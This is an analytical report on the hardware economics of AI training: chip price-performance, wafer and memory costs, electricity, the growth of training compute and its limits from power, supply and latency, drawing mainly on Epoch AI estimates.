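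Each of the larger sources of improvement can contribute less from now on. Dally estimates that instruction overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic on early GPUs, but uses only about 11% as much on current chips. Removing it completely would save only a tenth of the total energy. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from shorter number formats have already been made.

Manufacturers can keep increasing a chip's silicon area by adding more pieces of silicon. Each piece is already close to the largest that the printing equipment can make, so a bigger chip needs more pieces and uses more power. Adding pieces doesn't improve operations per joule, but it can improve operations per dollar because silicon is a small part of what a buyer pays.

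Newer chips cost more, so performance per dollar rises less than speed. By Somala's measure, a GB200 gives 76% more performance per dollar than an H100 at its 2025 price. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that advanced Hopper chips reach about 70% of Blackwell's performance per dollar in training, which puts Blackwell's advantage at only about 43%.

### Wafers and the cost of a transistor

Manufacturers print chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. In 2014 a wafer on TSMC's 28-nanometre process cost about $3,000, according to TechSpot, and Epoch AI estimates $17,000 for the process that makes the B200. Newer processes cost even more, though the published prices come from leaks. TrendForce relays one account in which a 3-nanometre wafer costs around $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer $30,000 or more, and another in which they cost $25,000–27,000 and roughly $30,000.

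The cost of a transistor depends on the price of the wafer and how many transistors fit on it. Moving from 3 to 2 nanometres raises transistor density by about 15%, according to *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* (Tom's Hardware). If wafer prices rise by 11–20%, as the second account implies, the cost per transistor hardly changes. If they rise by 50%, each transistor costs about 30% more. Design & Reuse argues that Moore's law no longer brings lower costs, but that argument relies on the 50% increase.

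Transistors look likely to cost more on TSMC's next process, A16. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 per A16 wafer, 50% more than a 2-nanometre wafer. A16 offers at most 10% more density, so each transistor would cost at least 36% more. Neither calculation allows for defective chips, which are usually more common on a new process. TechSpot notes that some observers think the cost per transistor has barely fallen since 28 nanometres. Cheaper transistors were the main reason computing became cheaper for most of the history of Moore's law, but on these figures they no longer contribute.

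This has had little effect on the price-performance of AI chips so far. About 65 pieces of silicon the size of the B200's fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI assumes that 40–70% of them work. At $17,000 per wafer, each working piece costs roughly $460, and the two in a B200 cost about $900. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to a 3-nanometre process. If the same area of silicon came from a $26,000 wafer with the same share of defects, that would add less than $500 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

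### Memory and the seller's margin

Memory costs much more than the silicon that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | $1,100 |
| Chips lost to faults in packaging | $1,000 |
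| Processor silicon | $900 |
| Other parts and assembly | about $500 |

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Newer chips carry more memory, and the price per gigabyte has also started to rise. Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

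Memory prices have risen enough in 2026 to noticeably increase the cost of whole systems. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley that memory makes up 26% of the cost of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, compared with 9% for a Blackwell rack. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that the newest memory will triple in price to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, 288 gigabytes, the amount in Nvidia's B300, would cost about $15,000, more than twice the production cost of an entire B200.

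At Morgan Stanley's total of $7.8 million, the rack costs about $108,000 per GPU, which buys 1.3 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. That is slightly below the average of 1.4 × 10^12 for chips bought at the end of 2025. The comparison understates Rubin's computing per dollar, because the rack price includes processors, cables and cooling, which Somala's figures exclude. But growth of 49% would raise the average for chips alone to about 2.1 × 10^12 by the end of 2026, and a Rubin GPU would have to cost about $67,000 or less to match that.

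The largest part of a B200's price is Nvidia's margin. At reported prices of $30,000–40,000, about 80% of what a buyer pays is gross profit, before research and other company costs. Nvidia's realised margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, which have lower margins. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%. If both the 80% and 85% figures are right, a somewhat smaller margin also helped improve price-performance from the H100 to the B200, since at an 85% margin the B200 would sell for about $43,000.

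Profit margins also explain why some chips look far cheaper than Nvidia's. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, almost six times as many as an H100. But Google designs the chip for its own use, so Somala prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If a B200 were priced at its production cost of $6,400, it would provide about 5.6 × 10^12. Google's advantage on this measure therefore comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, and a company that rents TPUs from Google pays Google's margin instead.

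A fall in Nvidia's margin could keep price-performance rising for several years without any technical progress. Cutting the price of a B200 from $35,000 to its production cost would improve price-performance 5.5-fold, as much as a little over five years of growth at 37% a year. Nvidia has no reason to cut the price that far, since it also has to pay for research and software. Stronger competition could force part of that cut, but a shortage of chips pushes prices up.

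### The floor that electricity sets

Even free chips would need electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. The number of operations that this energy can power is:

- at the H100's efficiency in FP16: 3.6 × 10^7 J × 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP
- at the estimated CMOS limit in FP16: 3.6 × 10^7 J × 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J ≈ 10^22 FLOP

A dollar spent on an H100 at $30,000 buys about 5 × 10^18 operations if the chip runs at its peak for five years. Over that time, a 700-watt chip uses 30,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $3,070 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, or about a tenth of the price of the chip. Servers and cooling roughly double the electricity, but they also add to the cost of the hardware.

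Price-performance as usually measured ignores the cost of electricity, so it could in principle grow without limit, but the full cost of computing cannot fall without limit. If H100s became free tomorrow, a buyer who still paid for electricity would get only about 11 times as many operations per dollar. Further improvement would have to come from efficiency or cheaper power. The 10^22 operations per dollar at the CMOS limit is about 2,000 times the H100's 5 × 10^18 operations per dollar of hardware, a gap of 11 doublings. Closing that gap would take 24 years from 2022 at 37% growth a year, or 19 years at 49%. Both are too short as forecasts, because they assume that none of the dollar is spent on chips.

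*GATE* uses the same method but arrives at a far higher ceiling of about 10^24 operations per dollar. It counts 4-bit operations, which raises the limit about 17-fold, and assumes that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, equivalent to electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. It notes that other bottlenecks may halt progress before either efficiency or energy prices reach their limits.

When electricity overtakes hardware as the main cost depends on which of them gets cheaper faster per operation. If it starts at a tenth of the cost of hardware, the time is:

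years = ln 10 / ln(growth factor of operations per dollar of hardware ÷ growth factor of operations per joule)

| Growth in operations per dollar of hardware | Growth in operations per joule | Years until electricity costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | never |
| 49% | 40% | 37 |
| 37% | 16% | 14 |
| 49% | 16% | 9 |
| 37% | 5% | 9 |
| 49% | 5% | 7 |

The first two rows describe recent trends, and later data fit them. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly constant. A B200 that draws 1,000 watts and costs $35,000 uses about $4,400 of electricity in five years, or 13% of its price. Over a longer period, hardware has become a larger expense relative to electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the price of each year's fastest GPU grew by 22.7% a year, while its power grew by only 8.6%.

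The lower rows require chips to keep getting cheaper after their efficiency gains have slowed to the pace of transistor improvements alone. This is unlikely to last, because shorter formats and specialised circuits raised operations per dollar and per joule together, so both would slow when those gains ran out. The main exceptions are lower margins and cheaper silicon, which could reduce chip prices without improving efficiency. If a B200 sold at its production cost of $6,400, its electricity over five years would cost about two-thirds as much as the chip. A price war could therefore make electricity a major cost within a few years, but on technical trends alone it would probably remain a smaller cost than the chip for decades.

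## What the growth of training compute has been made of

Price-performance has risen by 37–49% a year, but the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), according to Epoch AI. The trend line for models that ranked among the five largest of their time has climbed by a factor of about 10,000. Better chips account for only part of this growth; developers also spent far more, using more chips and running them for longer.

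### How Epoch AI estimates the trend

To estimate how fast training compute has grown, Epoch AI selects the models that were among the largest ever trained when they came out. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date, and the slope gives the growth rate. In 2024, it varied the cutoff from the top one to the top 20 models, and the rate stayed fairly stable.

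The choice of period and type of model matters more. Training compute for frontier models of all kinds grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Including two versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to simulate games, lowers the post-2018 rate to 3.3. Compute for language models grew much faster, at 9.5 times a year from 2017, because the early ones were far smaller than the largest models in other fields. They caught up around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and growth then slowed to 5.0 times a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

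As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and calculated how much training compute later models would have used if compute had grown by a factor of four or five each year. The table extends that check to 2026.

| Largest model | Date | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year from GPT-3 | At 5× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
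| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Not known | December 2026 | Not known | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

In 2026, xAI's Grok 4 still had the largest training compute of any model for which Epoch AI had an estimate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, near the bottom of the interval. xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025, was the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

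Many leading developers no longer publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute directly. For some models, Epoch AI can estimate parameters and data separately. For others, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it infers compute from benchmark scores and labels the result "low-precision". This method assumes the usual relation between compute and performance, so it would overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually good algorithms.

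The gap is worst for the most recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 fairly well but is weak evidence about the two years since.

Developers certainly had enough chips for runs larger than Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. If one of them gave 200,000 to a single run for 90 days, in FP8 and at 40% of peak speed, the total would be:

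2 × 10^5 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. But if the largest run of late 2026 were that size, growth since GPT-3 would average only 3.6 times a year. Reaching 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in the same 90 days would take about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

### Spending against hardware

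Training compute equals money spent times operations bought per dollar, so the growth rates of the two should multiply to about five. Epoch AI puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year and that of price-performance at 1.49:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Because the factors multiply, their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. Hardware's share of the growth is ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 ≈ 0.40 / 1.65, or 24%, and spending accounts for the other 76%.

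The close match with the measured trend is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. The price-performance figure also covers all the AI chips companies bought, most of which were never used in a frontier training run. Using the longer-run price-performance figure of 1.37 lowers hardware's share of fivefold growth to about 20%.

An older estimate of costs supports the opposite conclusion. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Frontier compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year over a similar period, so each dollar must have bought 4.2 / 2.4 = 1.75 times as many operations each year. That would give hardware 39% of the growth. But that share probably includes things other than better chips. Epoch AI found that utilisation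 also improved, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, among the 22 models with usable figures.

A third estimate, from the same analysis, does not use prices. It attributes just over a quarter of the growth since 2018 to speed per chip, two-fifths to the number of chips and a third to longer training runs. The growth rates of these three factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.17 measured directly, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Growth in speed per chip overstates technical progress, since manufacturers now put more silicon in each chip and charge more for it.

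A reasonable central estimate is that hardware accounts for a quarter of the growth in training compute, with a range of about a fifth to two-fifths. This agrees with a summary of the whole period since 2010, in which Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to increased spending.

If price-performance had stayed constant while spending kept growing at the same pace, training compute would have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, doubling every 6.6 months instead of every five months. The table shows the effect of stopping either source of growth for five years.

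| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5.2× | about 3,900× |
| Price-performance frozen | 3.5× | 525× |
| Spending frozen | 1.49× | 7.3× |

Freezing price-performance for five years makes the largest training run 7.3 times smaller than it would otherwise be, while freezing spending makes it 525 times smaller. A forecast of the next few years therefore depends much more on spending than on chip price-performance.

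But budgets may also depend on how much chips improve. If chip price-performance stopped improving, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run today would have to spend $52 billion on one in five years to keep compute growing 3.5-fold a year, or about $310 billion to keep it growing fivefold a year. Developers might also have spent less in the past if each dollar had bought less computing, and the accounting cannot measure that effect.

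### Smaller pretraining runs after GPT-4.5

Until 2025, nearly all the growth in training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In another stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes the behavior that led to good answers more likely.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run, and the results were disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but it used less than GPT-4.5.

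One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000, and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while it also needed them to serve customers and test ideas.

The old schedule, a hundredfold increase every two years, was also much faster than the trend of fivefold growth a year. It amounts to tenfold growth a year, which You calls unrealistic. Spread over three years, the same increase is 4.6-fold growth a year, close to the trend, so a gap of more than two years between record runs is not evidence that the trend has ended.

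The other reason was that reinforcement learning, for a while, gave gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. Developers could not keep scaling it up so quickly for long, because its cost was soon approaching that of pretraining. Transformer reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but that one of them, Josh You, did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

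A larger training run does not always produce a markedly better model. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result while other developers were improving their algorithms.

Developers tend to get fewer operations from the same chips in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts one token at a time, which often leaves the chips waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes in its cost estimates for two Chinese developers that chips run at 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and at most 20% in reinforcement learning. A developer that shifts spending towards reinforcement learning could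 therefore spend more on a model and still report fewer FLOP, even though both stages count towards the model's training compute.

### How developers divide their compute

The final run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. The rest goes to experiments, models the developer never releases, generating training data, and inference (running finished models for users). Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on compute for research and development.

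| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, the likely utilisation and the price of renting a GPU. The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

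These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP would probably be higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a carefully planned final run.

Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

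Final training runs make up an even smaller share of all compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. If final runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of the total.

Anthropic spends more of its computing budget on development than on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of this, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44% of a much smaller bill. The filing does not separate final training runs from other research.

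Total budgets are still growing fast enough to support roughly the old trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, or fourfold a year.

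If final runs keep a constant share of these budgets, they will also grow about fourfold a year. They could grow faster for a while if developers cut back on experiments. But a company that put all its R&D compute into one run could make that run only about ten times larger, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the fivefold rate.

Company accounts are a less reliable guide. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.5. That total includes all R&D costs, so compute spending may have grown at a different rate.

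These figures suggest that the largest runs have kept growing since Grok 4, probably less than fivefold a year. The evidence comes from budgets and chips, because nobody outside the companies has measured the runs.

### One run against the world's supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the quarter that ended in July 2026. As evidence against a further slowdown, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom ships for Google doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

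The total stock of chips grew faster than sales for a time because it started small. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in its newer data capacity rose only 2.6-fold in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

A run that grows fivefold a year therefore doubles its share of the world's chips every year. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the 200,000 in the example above are 1% of the total. The time before a run reaches any larger share is:

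years = ln(larger share / 1%) / ln(growth of the run ÷ growth of supply)

| Growth in chips used by the run | Growth in supply | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.5× | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 3.57× | 2.5× | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| 3.5× | 1.68× | 3.1 | 6.3 |

At the rates in the first row, one run would use a tenth of all AI chips by early 2029 and all of them by mid-2032. The third row accounts for longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so the number of chips could grow more slowly than training compute. This effect will end once developers no longer want longer runs.

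The last row assumes that price-performance stops improving. Spending on new chips has been growing by a factor of about 1.68 a year (2.5 divided by 1.49), close to the 70% annual growth in investment that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies. Slower chip improvement reduces the growth of the largest run and of the total supply by the same factor, so the run reaches the limit at almost the same time. The fivefold trend cannot continue indefinitely because budgets for the largest runs have been growing about twice as fast as the world's spending on chips, and better chips would not change that.

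A training run would need more compute than its developer has long before it needed every chip in the world. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If its compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, its share will rise from 10% to 50% in about 3.4 years. In a similar example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 33% faster than the world's. They would have about 80% within five years.

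After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require this investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Hardware progress would matter more if compute for the largest runs grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Price-performance, improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, would then supply 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, instead of about a quarter. Over five years, compute would grow 98-fold if chips kept improving at that rate, but only 13-fold if price-performance stopped improving.

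## Limits that may bind sooner than chip physics

A developer that can pay for a larger training run still needs enough electricity and chips, and has to finish the run in a reasonable time. Any of these requirements could hold back training compute years before CMOS chips reach their efficiency limit.

### Power

The power that a run draws equals its training compute divided by its length and by the operations its chips do per joule. Growth rates combine in the same way. If training compute grows fivefold a year, while run length and efficiency each grow by a factor of 1.4:

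growth in power = 5 / (1.4 × 1.4) ≈ 2.6 times a year

If efficiency stops improving, power demand grows by 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times a year.

| Growth in run length | Growth in efficiency | Growth in power demand | Time until power demand is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.6× | 2.5 years |
| 1.4× | none | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| none | 1.4× | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| none | none | 5× | 1.4 years |

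In a joint paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found that the power demand of frontier training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and that the largest runs drew over 100 megawatts. They forecast 2.2- to 2.9-fold annual growth, which would bring the largest runs to 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. They did not examine whether suppliers could provide that much power.

The largest sites in late 2026 have about one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts and SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946. These figures cover only the power for computing equipment; cooling and other overheads add 20–40%. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Growth from New Carlisle to Fairwater would be only about 1.7 times a year, but the ranking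 excludes projects not yet under construction.

According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year). Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). Dividing the second growth rate by the first shows that computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 43% a year, close to the trend for individual chips.

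Power supply has not yet held training compute below its past trend. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data center of that name has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak FP8 speed, it could perform 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 14 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. In under five months it could reach 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, the level implied for December 2026 by fivefold growth a year since GPT-3. However, SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so a single training run may not get all of its capacity.

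Efficiency matters more for later runs. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 9 gigawatts of IT power, as much as four sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin. After four more years of efficiency gains of 40% a year, the same run would need 2.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Fairwater Wisconsin alone.

A developer can also spread a run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange their corrections to the model. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that two round trips through an 11,000-kilometre fibre network take 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million exchanges in 300 days. The volume of data limits training more than this delay does. If each site had one 2024-era network switch, exchanging corrections for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about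 five seconds, and the largest possible run would be about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. More switches and fibres would raise that limit at a modest cost compared with the chips.

New power plants also cost little compared with the chips they power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant costs $900–2,500 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt used by the chips and their supporting equipment. Building and running the plants would add about 20% to the hardware cost. Epoch AI projected that this would rise to 40% by 2030 because it assumed that chips would get cheaper faster than they got more efficient. The power needed per dollar of chips has since stayed roughly constant, so the added cost may stay near 20% for longer.

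Time is the harder problem, because new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years and new power plants have waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, so developers increasingly plan to generate their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to run them on their own power, off the grid.

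xAI, SpaceX's AI business, powers its Colossus sites partly with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. In April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI ran turbines without permits. State regulators confirmed 46 temporary turbines, according to Cleanview. When the NAACP sought an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. On-site generation shortens the wait for power, but it can leave a site dependent on a permit dispute.

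### Wafers, packaging and memory

The supply of AI chips depends on wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one limits output.

Wafers were plentiful in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Packaging was scarcer, and TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024. Memory makers had nearly sold out their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. They were increasing output partly by switching production over from ordinary memory, which they can do only once. Epoch AI used the expansion plans for packaging and memory to project that output of AI processors would grow by 30–100% a year to 2030.

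Wafer supply could become the limit later, since Epoch AI expected output from the most advanced processes to grow by only 5–20% a year. If AI chips start with 5% of that output and need 60% more wafers each year while supply grows by 12%, their share reaches 43% after six years. Nvidia would then have to outbid phone makers for much of the capacity. That is possible, since one buyer, Apple, took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. Smaller transistors no longer reduce the need for wafers much, because new processes add so little density.

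Growth since then fits the projection. Sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If each year's chips are 44% faster than the previous year's, as the 2024 study assumed, the number of chips sold has grown by about 74% a year, in the upper half of the projected range. Some suppliers have expanded much faster for short periods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips.

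Making older chips does not avoid a shortage. IFP points out that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use much of the same memory, silicon and packaging, so when supply is tight, making more of one means making fewer of the other.

### How long a run can usefully last

A longer run gets more operations from the same chips, and run length for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a developer who starts early has to work with older algorithms and chips. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date, and its training run lasts T years. A longer run adds computing in proportion to T, but each extra year means starting from technology that is a year older. If algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g:

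value of the run ∝ T × e^(-gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3, and hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so the optimal training run lasts 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the optimal length could be anywhere from about six to fourteen months. By this formula, a one-year run achieves 94% of the maximum value and a two-year run achieves 46%.

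A hardware slowdown would change this limit only a little. If chips stopped improving altogether, the best run length would rise to 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months, because most of the disadvantage of starting early comes from missing better algorithms. The formula also overstates how much hardware progress favors shorter runs, since developers can add new chips during a run.

At 1.4-fold growth a year, frontier runs will reach the limit in about May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. After five years at the slower rate, the largest run would use 5.4 times less compute than it would have with fivefold growth. Adding enough chips would maintain fivefold growth, but power demand would then grow 3.6-fold a year even if efficiency kept improving.

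### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but as the scale grows it has to order chips, then construct buildings and power plants, and eventually pay for new chip factories.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
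|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because the returns on a much larger investment are uncertain. Investors would rather expand in steps and see the returns on each before paying for the next, and the wait between steps keeps getting longer. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI has over $15 billion worth of computing equipment and increases it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Growth in the compute used for individual training runs would slow later, because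 a company could keep it growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of its chips.

Recent construction has been faster than the table suggests. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The first 239 megawatts of IT power were running by October and 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after the start, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. Epoch AI had said its estimate of the delay could be too high by a factor of two. However, the speed of one data centre is weak evidence about chip factories, which account for the longest delays in the table.

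Planned dates also slip. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, but now expects it to stay at 1.1 million until its next expansion in early 2027.

Money may become a constraint too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings or outside finance to keep expanding. But a case study of Anthropic on the same site concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

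### The latency wall

A training run consists of many steps that have to happen in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips update its parameters before the next batch begins. More chips can share the work within a step, but they still have to wait for one another. These unavoidable delays add up to a minimum time for the run, known as the latency wall.

A language model has many layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Epoch AI's 2024 study counts four matrix multiplications in a row per layer. The chips go through every layer twice, once to make predictions and once to work out corrections, which makes eight. However small the task, each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and sharing the result among eight GPUs in a server takes another 9.2. The minimum delay is therefore:

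8 × (4.5 + 9.2) µs ≈ 110 µs per layer for each batch

A model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, so it could process about 210 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, a size that GPT-4 may have used, that is 1.3 × 10^16 tokens. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 640 trillion parameters, and training it would take 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

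Such a large model would have to be split across many servers, which makes communication slower. In the study's example, the delay rises to 400 microseconds per layer. A 1,000-layer model could then have only about a quarter as many parameters and process about a quarter as many tokens. The largest run would fall to roughly 4 × 10^30 FLOP.

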